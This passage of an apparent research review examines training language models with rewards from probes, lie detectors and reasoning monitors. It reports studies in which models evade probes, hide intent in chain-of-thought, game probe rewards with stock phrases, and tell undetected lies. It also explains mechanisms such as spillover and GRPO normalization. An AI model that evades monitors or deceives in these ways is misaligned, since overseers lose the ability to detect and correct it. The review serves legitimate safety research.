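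### When only the flagged behavior earns reward

When Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded a model for the behavior that the probe flagged, about 30% of the evasion remained when the text was identical. This is consistent with the policy-gradient argument, which rules out direct pressure on activations but not activation changes that come with changes in text. At about 30%, the effect is too large to dismiss as only a theoretical possibility.

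The 2026 review suggests that the results differ because only some of the models could earn high reward honestly. In Gupta and Jenner's experiment no honest response earned high reward, so a model could do well only by producing the flagged behavior and evading the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues' models could write real functions, and Fel and colleagues' model could work out the pattern in the arithmetic game. Once a penalty has made honest responses common, the model produces few flagged ones, so evading the probe would add little reward.

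This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it directly. The experiments differ in their models, tasks and probes, as well as in whether honesty is rewarded. The review leaves open whether probe penalties would change activations more on tasks where honest solutions are hard to find. Taufeeque and colleagues' runs without a penalty also complicate the explanation, because they produced severe drift even though evasion earned no reward. Reinforcing a cheat many times may be enough to change how a model encodes it.

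A direct test would keep the model, the task and the probe the same and vary only how much reward an honest response can earn. At each setting, researchers would do one run with the probe reward and one without, then measure drift in both on the same text. If the gap between the two runs grew as honesty became less rewarding, the explanation would gain support. If both runs drifted equally, the cause would be the reinforced behavior and not the probe. Wong and colleagues already vary the difficulty of their coding problems, so they could add this measurement without designing a new task.

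The difference matters for hard tasks, where an honest answer can earn the reward but the model almost never finds one. For a model early in training, such a task is close to one where no honest answer can earn the reward. The reassuring measurements come mainly from tasks where honest answers were easy to find.

### Correcting false claims with a frozen-copy probe

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* is the most developed use of a probe reward so far. In its system, probes monitor the text as the model writes it and flag likely errors. The model then samples 32 possible corrections or retractions for each flagged error, and other probes select the best. After training, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations (false factual claims) than the original Gemma model.

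Prasad and colleagues attribute only 10 of the 58 percentage points to the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. They attribute another 35 to the model writing more carefully after corrections are inserted into its text, and 13 to the corrections themselves. Even without the training, the original model gained about 25 points from inserted corrections. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 on average, against 63.6), so it had not reduced its errors by saying less.

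To test whether the reward probes still worked after 360 training steps, the researchers used them to choose among corrections, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same, so the probes could still rank corrections, though this result comes from only one run. The comparison tested only ranking, so a uniform shift in scores could have gone unnoticed.

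The experiment by Prasad and colleagues doesn't establish the conclusion in their accompanying post that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The reward came from a frozen copy of the model, so changing the trained model's activations could not by itself have raised the reward. The experiment did show that ordinary drift was too small to spoil the probes, which is useful to know but is little evidence of how a live probe would have fared.

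The policy also had less opportunity to evade the probe through its text than it would have if the probe's score were the only reward. The researchers multiplied that score by two ratings from the original model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, so a strange or irrelevant correction received little reward even if the probe scored it highly. They acknowledge that further optimization might still find ways around the probe. The same commercial model with web search supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results, so errors common to both stages could go unnoticed, although the researchers also checked examples by hand.

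Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings because it is developing a training platform and has reproduced this method on it. Fel and colleagues also work there. Their paper does report failures, including runs where longer training against a frozen-copy reward produced repetitive refusals and long moralizing passages that scored as harmless. The model's answers became useless in those runs, although the old probe remained fairly accurate on saved text. Independent replications would carry more weight, especially if they used live probes.

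### Toxicity training without a policy gradient

Wehner and Fritz also found that probes still worked after training, but neither of their methods uses a policy gradient. Their preference training with DPO reduced toxic replies from 23% to 14% when a single probe ranked the candidates, and to 11% when a text classifier did. That probe still had an AUC of 0.98 after training.

They suggest that preference training on probe scores preserved the features that the probe detects because the model had to tell good replies from bad ones. But whether a probe or a classifier ranked the replies, the model learned only from the chosen and rejected texts and never received the probe's score. Any difference between the probe-trained and classifier-trained models must therefore come from which pairs the probe selected, or from chance in a single run. They also evaluated probes on activations from each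 model's new replies, so changes in both text and encoding affected the result.

The other method did optimize the activations directly, by adding the probe's score to the loss while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the probe term and to 35% with it, a difference of only 3 points on 100 test prompts. The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.94 with the term and 0.97 without it, while newly fitted probes reached 0.97.

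This damage is much smaller than Fel and colleagues found when they let the gradient through. The difference could be due to weaker pressure, since the probe term barely changed behavior here either. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless replies, leaving their order mostly intact. If so, recalibrating the threshold would restore much of the detector's accuracy. Their results show that direct pressure doesn't always ruin a probe quickly, but not what a policy gradient would do.

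### Whether a rewarded direction starts to affect behavior

A probe may read a direction that the model doesn't use. Researchers test for this by adding a vector along that direction to the activations (*steering*) and checking whether the output changes. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, examined whether rewarding a probe's score could make an unused direction influence the model.

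One experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on problems where it had to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. Ordinary reinforcement learning made correctness easier to read from the activations, and a probe at the end of the reasoning reached an AUC of 0.98. A probe fitted before that training still scored 0.95 afterwards, so drift was small. Training then continued with a policy gradient, using the probe's estimate of correctness as the only reward.

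Accuracy and the probe's average score moved together for about the first 30 steps, but over the full 100 steps accuracy fell from 57% to 32% while the probe's score rose to 0.99. In a second run, which started before the ordinary reinforcement learning, every response eventually contained several stock phrases of careful reasoning, such as "step by step", whether or not the arithmetic was right. The probe had been trained on examples in which careful-sounding text usually led to correct answers. The model could reproduce that style without getting the answers right, so most of this failure is visible in the text.

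Yeung and Ramaswamy also ran the same steering test before and after the probe training. Before training, pushing along the probe's direction affected accuracy no more than pushing in a random direction. After training, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one. Another direction that predicted correctness, but that the reward had not targeted, showed no such advantage. They conclude that the rewarded direction had become causally active.

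If that held up, it would be an internal change that none of the probe comparisons measure, because a probe could read a direction as accurately as before even if the model had begun to use that direction differently. But the evidence is weak. The test used fewer than 100 partial solutions, so an 8-point difference amounts to about eight answers, with a standard error of about 6 points. Accuracy was 23.7% without steering, 25.3% with the probe's direction and 17.0% with the random direction, so most of the difference came from the random direction lowering accuracy. At twice the steering strength, the probe's direction did worse than the random one.

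In an unusual scoring arrangement, the project's probe read a separate copy of the model, which the researchers reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round. Changes in activations could therefore affect later rewards, much as they would with a live probe. The project did not measure these changes by running identical text through the models before and after probe training.

The collapse in accuracy is better supported than the claim about causation, because it occurred from both starting points and the researchers could check every answer exactly. The collapse also depended on the probe being the only reward. When they multiplied the probe's score by the result of the exact check, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, and the model stayed about as accurate as when the check alone was the reward.

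## Evidence from other rewards that pass no gradient through the judge

Few experiments have used a probe's score as a policy-gradient reward, but developers have trained models on many other scores without backpropagating through them. These scores come from monitors that read a model's written reasoning, from reward models, and from the model's own confidence. Byrnes adds the example of the human brain, which he thinks rewards itself partly for what it believes. None of these cases involves a live probe on a middle layer, so their relevance to probe rewards depends on what the score measures and which weights the reward can change.

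### Monitors that read the reasoning

Many models work through a problem in a *chain of thought* before answering. This text can contain evidence of misbehavior that the answer lacks, such as a plan to return a stored answer, so developers use another language model, the monitor, to read it and flag suspicious passages. If developers turn the flags into a penalty, the training program treats the penalty as a plain number, as it does a probe's score.

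Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that models trained against a monitor that read their reasoning learned to write reasoning that hid their intent. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) describes the general risk that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning may leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave.

Passing no gradient through the monitor did not prevent evasion, because the model's reasoning is sampled text, and 16 rollouts for one prompt contain 16 different chains of thought. If all of them cheat but only some mention the cheat, the penalty lowers the reward of those that mention it, and the update favors the others. Activations don't vary in this way, because a given set of weights always computes the same activations on the same text. The result is therefore strong evidence that training can produce evasive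 text, but little evidence about whether it alters activations.

A monitor is also easier to evade than a probe in one respect. The model can omit its plan from its reasoning if it can carry out the plan without writing it down. That may not be enough to evade a probe, because the model still has to compute the cheat in its activations. It would have to produce text on which that computation happens to score low. Such text should be rarer for a good probe than reasoning that omits the plan is for a monitor, although Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models found many lies that a mediocre detector missed.

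Some defenders of probe rewards oppose training against chain-of-thought monitors for a related reason. If the model stops writing its plan and works it out internally, no other text monitor can detect the plan. After training against one probe, however, researchers can still try probes at other layers or fit new ones.

### When the reward depends only on the answer

OpenAI says it aims to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains of thought. A developer can follow this policy by showing the grader only the final answer. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) reports that rewarding only the answer can still change the reasoning, an effect called *spillover*.

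The policy-gradient formula shows how this happens. Let z be the reasoning and a the answer. The log-probability of the whole response is log π(z) + log π(a | z), so a reward R(a) that depends only on the answer gives the update

R(a)·∇log π(z) + R(a)·∇log π(a | z).

The first term reinforces whatever reasoning came before a highly rewarded answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes training as effectively a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching such an answer.

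Suppose a model always cheats on the sorting task, and the grader gives 0 to any answer that admits it and 1 to any other. The model admits the cheat in 60% of its answers when its reasoning plans the cheat openly, and in 10% when its reasoning is silent about it. The average reward is therefore 0.4 for open reasoning and 0.9 for silent reasoning. If 90% of the reasoning is open at first, the overall average is 0.45, so silent reasoning earns 0.45 more than average and open reasoning 0.05 less. Training therefore makes the reasoning less candid, even though the grader reads none of it.

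A developer could drop the first term from the update, but the second term would still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to write bland answers may start to reason blandly too.

Only the shared-weights effect has a close counterpart for activations, because the model doesn't sample its activations. But the update still changes them in ways that make rewarded text more likely, much as it changes the reasoning in ways that make rewarded answers more likely. Spillover is therefore a reason to expect activations to drift during any training that changes the text, and researchers have measured such drift.

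Spillover doesn't show that the drift would lower a probe's score. In the example, the reasoning becomes less candid because candid reasoning leads to candid answers. A probe's score would fall for a similar reason only if activations along its direction made the penalized text more likely. For instance, if the model uses that direction to produce deceptive wording, penalizing the wording might weaken those activations. If the direction only reflects what the model has already written, the argument gives no reason to expect a change.

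### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI discovered in 2026 that it had mistakenly shown chains of thought to some of its graders while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could detect misbehavior from the chains of thought. Anthropic made similar mistakes, and about 8% of the chains of thought in training reached the reward function for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

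Redwood, an AI safety research group, also reviewed OpenAI's evidence before publication. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, its reviewer judges that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. Reading the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and OpenAI's overall measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure.

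A small effect could still matter without showing up in either measurement. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. The reviewer imagines that 0.1% of those responses mentioned a misaligned goal in the reasoning and that the grader marked them down. That would be about 15 in every million responses (the review gives a figure ten times higher). Over a long enough run, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed readable. The reviewer considers this plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%.

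The same problem could affect measurements of probes. A probe's AUC on common kinds of deception could stay the same while the model learned to produce a rare kind that the probe misses.

The review also gives a rough way to compare weak rewards with strong ones. If reading the reasoning accounts for a fraction ε of the standard deviation of the reward, then training on N responses should change the reasoning about as much as training on εN responses whose reward depends only on the reasoning. By this estimate, a probe penalty that accounts for 1% of the standard deviation over 10 million rollouts would have about the same effect as 100,000 rollouts with the probe as the only reward, which is nearly twice as many rollouts as in each of Wong and colleagues' 200-step runs. A weak penalty in a large training run could therefore have a larger effect than a strong one in a small experiment.

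The reviewer derives this estimate from simple policy gradients with small learning rates. In GRPO, a weak penalty can have a larger effect. If all 16 responses to a prompt pass the test, their rewards differ only by their probe penalties. Even if those penalties differ only in the third decimal place, dividing by the standard deviation turns the differences into advantages of normal size. As the model masters its tasks, all responses will pass in more groups, and the probe could come to determine most of the remaining updates. Developers can avoid this by leaving out the division.

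The accidents are weak evidence about whether activations change, because OpenAI measured their effect on written reasoning. Redwood's reviewer also finds it very plausible that spillover from ordinary rewards, or training on text from earlier models, affected monitorability more than the accidental grading did.

### Reward models as probes

Developers have used learned reward models for years without much apparent damage to interpretability research. A reward model is typically a language model with a *linear head*, which computes a score w·h + b from a last-layer activation vector h. Some interpretability researchers point out that this head is essentially a probe on the last layer, so they suggest that the long use of reward models is a reason to worry less about probe rewards.

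Training with a reward model is most like training with a frozen-copy probe, because a reward model is normally a separate network that reads only the policy's text. Even if interpretability tools still work as well on models trained this way, that doesn't show what would happen with a live probe.

The reward model also differs somewhat from a frozen copy of the policy, because developers usually train its other layers together with the head, so its activations adapt to predicting what people prefer. A probe has to use whatever the model already represents. A reward model is also meant to measure how good an answer is, while a deception probe should detect when the model says something it represents as false.

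The absence of evident harm is still mildly reassuring. Researchers routinely fit working probes to chat models trained with learned rewards, so this training doesn't make activations unreadable in general. But a careful test would include a comparison model trained without the reward model and check whether probes fitted before training still worked afterwards. Few people had reason to look for such damage when the reward model wasn't also their tool for auditing the policy's internals.

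A developer could turn a reward model into a live probe by putting its head on the policy's own last layer. Changes to the activations would be harder to hide from the KL penalty there than in a middle layer. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, while an activation vector has only a few thousand numbers, so if the output matrix stays fixed, two different vectors will almost always give different token probabilities. The KL penalty would therefore reflect a change in the last layer's activations. When a middle layer's activations change, later layers can compensate and leave the output probabilities as they were.

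This protection is incomplete if the head reads the activation at the marker that ends the response, a common place to take a score. The model samples nothing after that marker, so the KL penalty doesn't apply to the output probabilities at that position, and the policy gradient doesn't pass through the activation. Training could change the activation only as a side effect of changing weights that the model uses elsewhere in the response.

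### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Confidence rewards are closer to live-probe rewards, because the reward for the same text can change as the weights of the model in training change. A common measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, −Σ p·log p over the probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is low when the model puts most of the probability on one token.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models to be more confident, without telling them which answers were correct. One method differentiated the entropy on sampled text, which is the equivalent of letting the gradient pass through a probe. Another used the negative of the same entropy as a policy-gradient reward. A third rewarded each response with its own log-probability. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics and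 coding tests.

| Training | Responses per prompt | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Entropy differentiated | 1 | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Entropy as reward | 4 | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| Log-probability as reward | 4 | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| GRPO with checked answers | 4 | 42.1% | 25.4% |

The policy gradient did at least as well as differentiation, but it used four times as many responses and about 13 times as much computation. The comparison therefore can't show which gradient is more effective.

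Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, work out how the two methods are related. If H(y) is the sum of the token entropies along a response y, the gradient of the model's total entropy is

E[H(y)·∇log π(y)] + E[∇H(y)].

The gradient of the expected score has a likelihood term and a direct term, as for a live probe. Using entropy as a reward keeps only the likelihood term, while differentiating the entropy on sampled text keeps only the direct term. But when the score is the response's own log-probability, the direct term averages to zero, so the policy gradient alone gives the full gradient.

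Suppose a model gives a one-token answer, "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. Its entropy is about 0.50 whichever word it samples, so a reward of negative entropy is the same for every rollout and the policy gradient favors neither answer. If the reward is instead the log-probability, it is −0.22 for "yes" and −1.61 for "no", so training makes "yes" more common and the entropy falls. The average reward is −0.50 in both cases, so whether a policy gradient can improve a score depends on how the score varies between sampled texts, not only on its average.

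In longer responses, entropy does vary between texts, because early words affect how certain the model is about later ones. The policy gradient can then favor texts on which the model is already confident. Huang and colleagues tested the two terms separately and together on Whisper, a speech-recognition model. For each recording, they made ten updates to a small set of weights and then reset the model. With several sampled transcriptions per update, the likelihood term reduced errors more than the direct term did, and using both generally worked best. With one sample per update, the likelihood term was unstable and did worse.

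Selection among texts can therefore improve accuracy a lot when the score depends on the model's own weights, although restoring the direct term usually improves it further. But these experiments didn't measure how far the entropy fell on the same text. Researchers could measure that by saving a set of responses and computing each trained model's entropy on them, just as they can measure drift by running identical text through the original and trained models.

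Even that measurement would probably overstate the risk for a probe, because entropy, unlike a probe's score, depends directly on the token probabilities that the policy gradient changes. Reinforcing a token that already has most of the probability generally lowers the entropy at that position.

Entropy also falls in training that doesn't reward low entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports sharp falls during ordinary training on problems with checkable answers and attributes them mainly to tokens with a positive advantage. Entropy fell on the prompts as well as the responses, and it fell faster on prompts like those used in training. To measure how much a confidence reward contributes to the fall, researchers therefore need a comparison run without that reward, as they do when measuring the effect of a probe reward.

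Another weakness that confidence rewards share with probes is that the score may have little to do with what the developer wants. Agarwal and colleagues found no improvement when they minimized entropy on questions about individual people's values, where a confident answer is not necessarily a better one. Their Llama model, which was weaker at mathematics before training, also gained less than the Qwen models.

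### Rewards for beliefs in the brain

People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. Byrnes argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that the brain's innate reward system must therefore respond to particular activity inside a learned model of the world. In his view, this makes compassion a natural example of training with a reward based on internal representations.

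Byrnes thinks this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong. Desires assign a value to each thought or plan, and they change in response to reward. In his deliberately simplified model, desires are a linear function of beliefs. The reward system reads the beliefs but directly changes only the desires, so no reward gradient makes the beliefs harder to read.

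Policy-gradient training with a live probe provides only part of this separation, because the reward still updates the weights that compute the activations the probe reads. A probe that reads a frozen copy of the model provides more separation, but the copy stops learning, while the beliefs in Byrnes's account keep improving through prediction.

Separation doesn't prevent evasion through behavior. Byrnes believes that many autistic adults find some innate social reactions overwhelming and learn to avoid triggering them, for instance by avoiding eye contact. In his account, they still understand that someone is angry, but the innate reaction doesn't occur. Avoiding the reaction while keeping the belief accurate resembles producing evasive text more than altering activations.

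A reader of Byrnes's post offered a simpler explanation for compassion, suggesting that the brain's way of detecting other people's feelings may be robust because understanding others is useful in so many situations. Byrnes replied that this usefulness would keep the understanding accurate but would not ensure that the reward system could still detect it. Another reader doubted that the brain has a reward system of this kind for anything as complex as caring about other people's mental states. The example therefore depends on a disputed theory of the brain, and Byrnes says the brain-like design might not work for AI.

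Another suggestion under the post was *gradient routing*, which would apply the updates from an internal reward only to the weights responsible for desires. Standard language models have no separate sets of weights for beliefs and desires. The reader who proposed the method said that such weights might not exist, and that creating them might make the model less capable.

A developer could make a cruder separation, without identifying any desires, by freezing the input embeddings and every layer up to the one that the probe reads, and letting reinforcement learning update only the later layers. The activations at the probe's layer would stay the same for any given text, so a live probe would give the same scores as a frozen copy. The policy could still learn to write evasive text. The frozen layers also couldn't adapt to the new task unless the developer continued to train them on predicting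 text, as the brain does with beliefs in Byrnes's account. That training could cause representation drift, but the probe reward would affect the drift only if the developer trained them on the policy's own outputs.

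## How model size and capability change the outcome

Most of the training experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but developers would want to use detectors on much larger ones. A larger model may represent the difference between truth and lies more clearly, which would help a detector, but it may also find more quickly the lies that the detector misses.

### Better detectors and better evasion

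Cundy and Gleave fitted lie detectors to Llama models of four sizes. Their AUC rose from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.989 at 3 billion, 0.993 at 8 billion and 0.995 at 70 billion. The chance that a random lie scores below a random truthful answer therefore fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. A better detector lets a developer catch more lies for the same number of false alarms.

A more capable reward model may have the opposite effect. It needs fewer examples to learn from, so it may reproduce the labellers' blind spots even when a good detector leaves few undetected lies in its training data.

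Cundy and Gleave simulated a stronger reward model instead of testing a larger one. They trained it on the exact reward for each answer, which revealed whether the detector had caught a lie. Their ordinary reward model was trained only on which of two answers the labeller preferred. With the stronger reward model, the detector had to catch roughly 15 percentage points more lies before GRPO produced honest models.

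Even the stronger reward model recognized only 35% of undetected lies when the detector caught 88% of lies, and 55% when the detector caught 70%. The trained models' rate of lying rose from about 25% in the first setting to about 90% in the second. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy alone can explain such a large increase.

The earlier formula for the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the original model suggests that a modest improvement in the reward model could turn a mostly honest policy into a mostly deceptive one. The formula multiplies the odds of undetected deception by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap between an undetected lie and the truth and β is the KL coefficient. Raising the rate of undetected deception from 25% to 90% multiplies its odds by 27. With Cundy and Gleave's usual β of 0.1, the reward model would only have to raise its estimate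 of the gap by 0.33, when the full gap is 1.

This experiment gave the reward model more information, which isn't the same as making it larger. Cundy and Gleave tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the results were too noisy to show a clear trend with size. At every size, the trained models were mostly honest if the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

### From 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

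*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, 2026) extended this comparison to five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. A detector again used the original model's activations to select which answers the reliable but expensive labellers would check.

The researchers used a close variant of GRPO and changed how they applied the KL penalty. The same KL coefficient lets models of different sizes move different distances from their starting points, so they adjusted it during training to keep every policy at a KL divergence of about 0.15 from its reference model, the version already fine-tuned on the labellers' preferred answers. They also set the detectors to catch the same share of lies at every model size, using five detection rates from 60% to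 99%.

With detectors that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception after training fell from 34% of responses for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The researchers tested for trends with a Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether a quantity tends to fall across ordered groups. For Llama, the decline was clear when the detector caught at least 80% of lies (p ≤ 0.003), even without the 405-billion-parameter model, which they trained only once per setting. At lower detection rates, the decline was barely significant (p = 0.041) and depended on that model. For Qwen, the decline was clear at detection rates of 90% and 99% (p < 0.001) but not significant at 70% or below.

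Much of the improvement seems to come from the small end of the range. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters had undetected deception rates of roughly 10–20%. The 405-billion-parameter model had a similar rate, 14%, despite being about 50 times the size of the 8-billion model. The trend is therefore good evidence that very small models do worse, but weak evidence that models larger than 405 billion parameters would do better.

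The difference in KL control probably doesn't explain why Cundy and Gleave saw no trend. Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated their Llama runs with a fixed KL coefficient and found similar rates of undetected deception at each size. Cundy and Gleave compared only three sizes, so noise could easily have hidden a trend.

### Why a detector that misses 1% can leave 34%

The 1% and the 34% measure different things. The 1% is the share of lies in the labeled dataset that scored below the threshold used in training. The 34% is the share of all the trained model's responses that GPT-4o judged deceptive and that also scored below 0.999. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the 0.999 threshold to compare all their runs, but it is much more lenient than the training threshold. At 0.999, Cundy and Gleave's 8-billion-parameter detector caught only about 80% of the lies in the dataset.

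In one published example, a risk specialist asked an AI system about signs of fraud after the system had been forced to overlook fraud in several insurance claims. The smallest Llama model, after training, replied that there were "No immediate patterns or concerns." The detector gave this lie a score of 0.967, which is high enough to be flagged at many thresholds but counts as undetected here.

The lenient threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it missed 20% of lies, a model that lied in every response would have an undetected deception rate of only 20%. The smallest model must have told lies that were harder to detect than those in the dataset, unless the threshold misses far more lies at 1 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

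Training may have selected such lies. Policies deceived undetected more often when their reward models ranked undetected lies further above honest answers, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.87 across the Llama runs and between 0.73 and 0.94 for Qwen. But the reward models' preference for undetected lies weakened as the detectors caught more lies, so selection should have been weakest in the runs with 99% detection. In the larger models, reinforcement learning with detectors that caught at least 90% of lies reduced undetected deception below the reference model's rate, whereas selection for undetected lies should have increased it.

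The detector may instead have failed on a new kind of text. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted their standard detectors to short answers written mainly by more capable models, whereas the trained policies wrote their own. In a separate test, they collected lies from the original Llama models, usually after instructing them to deceive. The detectors almost always recognized the instructed lies but flagged only 9% of the uninstructed ones at 8 billion parameters and 2% at 70 billion.

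The models told these spontaneous lies before any training against the detector, so reinforcement learning could not have selected them. Most were subtle, such as omissions or euphemisms, and some were hardly lies at all. In one case, a religious leader asked whether donation shipments were safe, and the supposedly deceptive answer disclosed that explosives had passed through undetected. The detector scored both this answer and the truthful one at 0.09.

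Failure on new text is therefore the better explanation for the larger models. Selection may have contributed more in the smaller models, where reinforcement learning did not produce the same drop below the reference model's rate.

Errors by the judge also make the remaining deception hard to interpret. The judge, GPT-4o, disagreed with a human on 7 of 50 test answers (14%), and the largest model's undetected deception rate is also 14%. If the judge wrongly labels even a modest share of honest answers as deceptive, the model's true rate could be considerably lower.

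### What a fixed detection rate leaves uncontrolled

The models differ in honesty before this training, even when every detector is set to catch the same share of lies. The smallest models initially gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Some of this difference is likely to remain after training because the KL limit keeps each policy close to its reference model.

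Many of the small models' false statements were probably mistakes. Under the judge's instructions, a response is deceptive if it tries to make the reader believe something that the context doesn't support. In one example, the context said that a wellness program had reduced staff stress by 15%, and the smallest Llama reference model replied that the program had not achieved the desired 15% reduction. The judge called this deceptive, but the detector gave it a score of only 0.071. A lie detector has little to detect if the model has misread the context. Part of the trend with size may therefore come from larger models understanding what they read better, rather than from training making them more honest.

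Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to separate the influence of the starting point from that of the reward model. They used regression to predict each policy's undetected deception from two measurements: how often its reference model already deceived undetected, and how well its reward model ranked undetected lies above honest answers. Higher values of either predicted more undetected deception. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the two influences did not differ significantly in strength.

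This regression helps explain why the overall trend was favorable. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models ranked undetected lies above honest answers more reliably, as the pessimistic argument predicts, but the larger models' more honest starting points made up for this. The evidence is only correlational because size affects both measurements. Some sets also had very few runs (one had only five), so a real difference between the two influences could have gone unnoticed.

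In their discussion, the researchers suggest that the improvement comes mainly from larger models learning more efficiently from examples. The regression doesn't test this directly, and the differences in honesty before training are a simpler explanation. To separate the two explanations, researchers could fine-tune models of different sizes to deceive equally often before introducing the detector. If the larger models still became more honest, their initial honesty could not be the reason.

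The table shows how much each stage of training contributed at 8 billion parameters, with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. The researchers judged the same 200 responses at each stage with two prompts: Cundy and Gleave's original and a stricter one that catches more lies of omission.

| Stage of training | Deceptive, original prompt | Deceptive, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 8B | 23.5% | 30% |
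| After supervised fine-tuning | 39% | 47% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 74% |

Supervised fine-tuning increased deception before reinforcement learning began. This is unsurprising, because the model was imitating answers that the simulated labeller preferred, and with this detector about 30% of those answers were lies. Even with a detector that catches 99% of lies, about one preferred answer in eight would be a lie, mostly because the labeller still chooses a detected lie over the truth 12% of the time. Some of the deception in these experiments therefore comes from noisy labels rather than evasion.

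The two prompts' labels differed most after reinforcement learning. A person who reviewed the 33 responses with conflicting labels, without seeing those labels, called 28 deceptive, matching the stricter prompt's labels. The models often played down a problem or changed the subject instead of denying it. Cundy and Gleave's original figures may therefore understate deception most in the models that had learned to evade the detector.

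Larger models' detectors generally raised fewer false alarms at the same detection rate. A developer with a fixed budget for checking flagged answers could therefore use a lower threshold on a larger model and catch more lies. Comparing models at a fixed detection rate also does not show this advantage.

In these experiments, honesty was easier for the larger models to learn in that they gave honest answers more often at the start. A capable model that had already learned to cheat would not have this advantage.

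### Detectors fitted to the wrong data

The favorable trend depends on fitting the detector to data like that used in training. A developer may have no labeled lies from the new task, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also fitted detectors to two other datasets. MASK contains 1,000 examples where the system prompt pressures a model to lie, and TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple statements, half of them false.

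The transferred detectors generally led to about as much undetected deception as detectors fitted to the task itself, but raised many more false alarms. The first three columns of the table come from Hollinsworth and colleagues and cover detectors set to catch 90% of lies. The last two show what would happen with 10,000 responses, 500 of them lies. Each detector would catch 450 of those lies.

| Model family | Data used to fit the detector | Honest responses flagged | Honest responses flagged out of 9,500 | Share of flagged responses that are lies |
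|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Same task | 0.3% | about 30 | 94% |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | about 350 | 56% |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 1,330 | 25% |
| Qwen | Same task | 1.9% | about 180 | 71% |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% | about 4,100–6,400 | 7–10% |

When labellers check every flagged answer, false alarms mainly cost money. The cheaper scheme penalizes every flagged answer without checking it, so it also penalizes honest answers flagged by mistake. Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs had suggested that this could increase lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see an increase, even in an 8-billion-parameter model whose transferred detector flagged about half of honest answers. They suggest, but did not test, that plainly honest answers may still have received higher rewards on average than ambiguous ones.

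That result is encouraging for probe penalties, which also punish some honest answers by mistake. But a reward model trained on many labels can average out some of their errors, while a direct penalty applies each of the probe's errors to the response itself. If the probe consistently flags one kind of honest answer, training would make that kind less common.

A mismatch can also arise within the same task. When the researchers fitted a detector to prewritten answers and then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its own answers, the detector flagged more than half of honest responses when set to a high detection rate. Larger models did not reliably solve the problem, since a detector fitted to the model's own answers and used on prewritten ones caused far more false alarms at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

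*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) suggests that larger models are not always easier to probe. It scored how well standard deception probes withstand changes in writing style. The score rose from 0.652 at 1 billion parameters to 0.759 at 4 billion, then fell to 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485 at 27 billion. Fitting the probes to more varied styles solved the problem at both 4 and 27 billion. The 27-billion-parameter model still contained usable information about deception, but the standard probes had relied too much on narrow features of style.

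Those probes also detected when a prompt had told the model to deceive, whether or not the response was deceptive. This could be why Hollinsworth and colleagues' detectors caught instructed lies so much more often than spontaneous ones. If so, the high AUCs on large models partly measure how well a probe detects that a model is following an instruction to lie, which is less useful for catching a model that lies without being told to, whether or not training rewarded lying.

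### What these studies leave open about activations

Neither Cundy and Gleave nor Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how model size affects the training pressure on activations. Both studies used the detector only to help label the data, so a model could not have raised its reward just by changing its activations.

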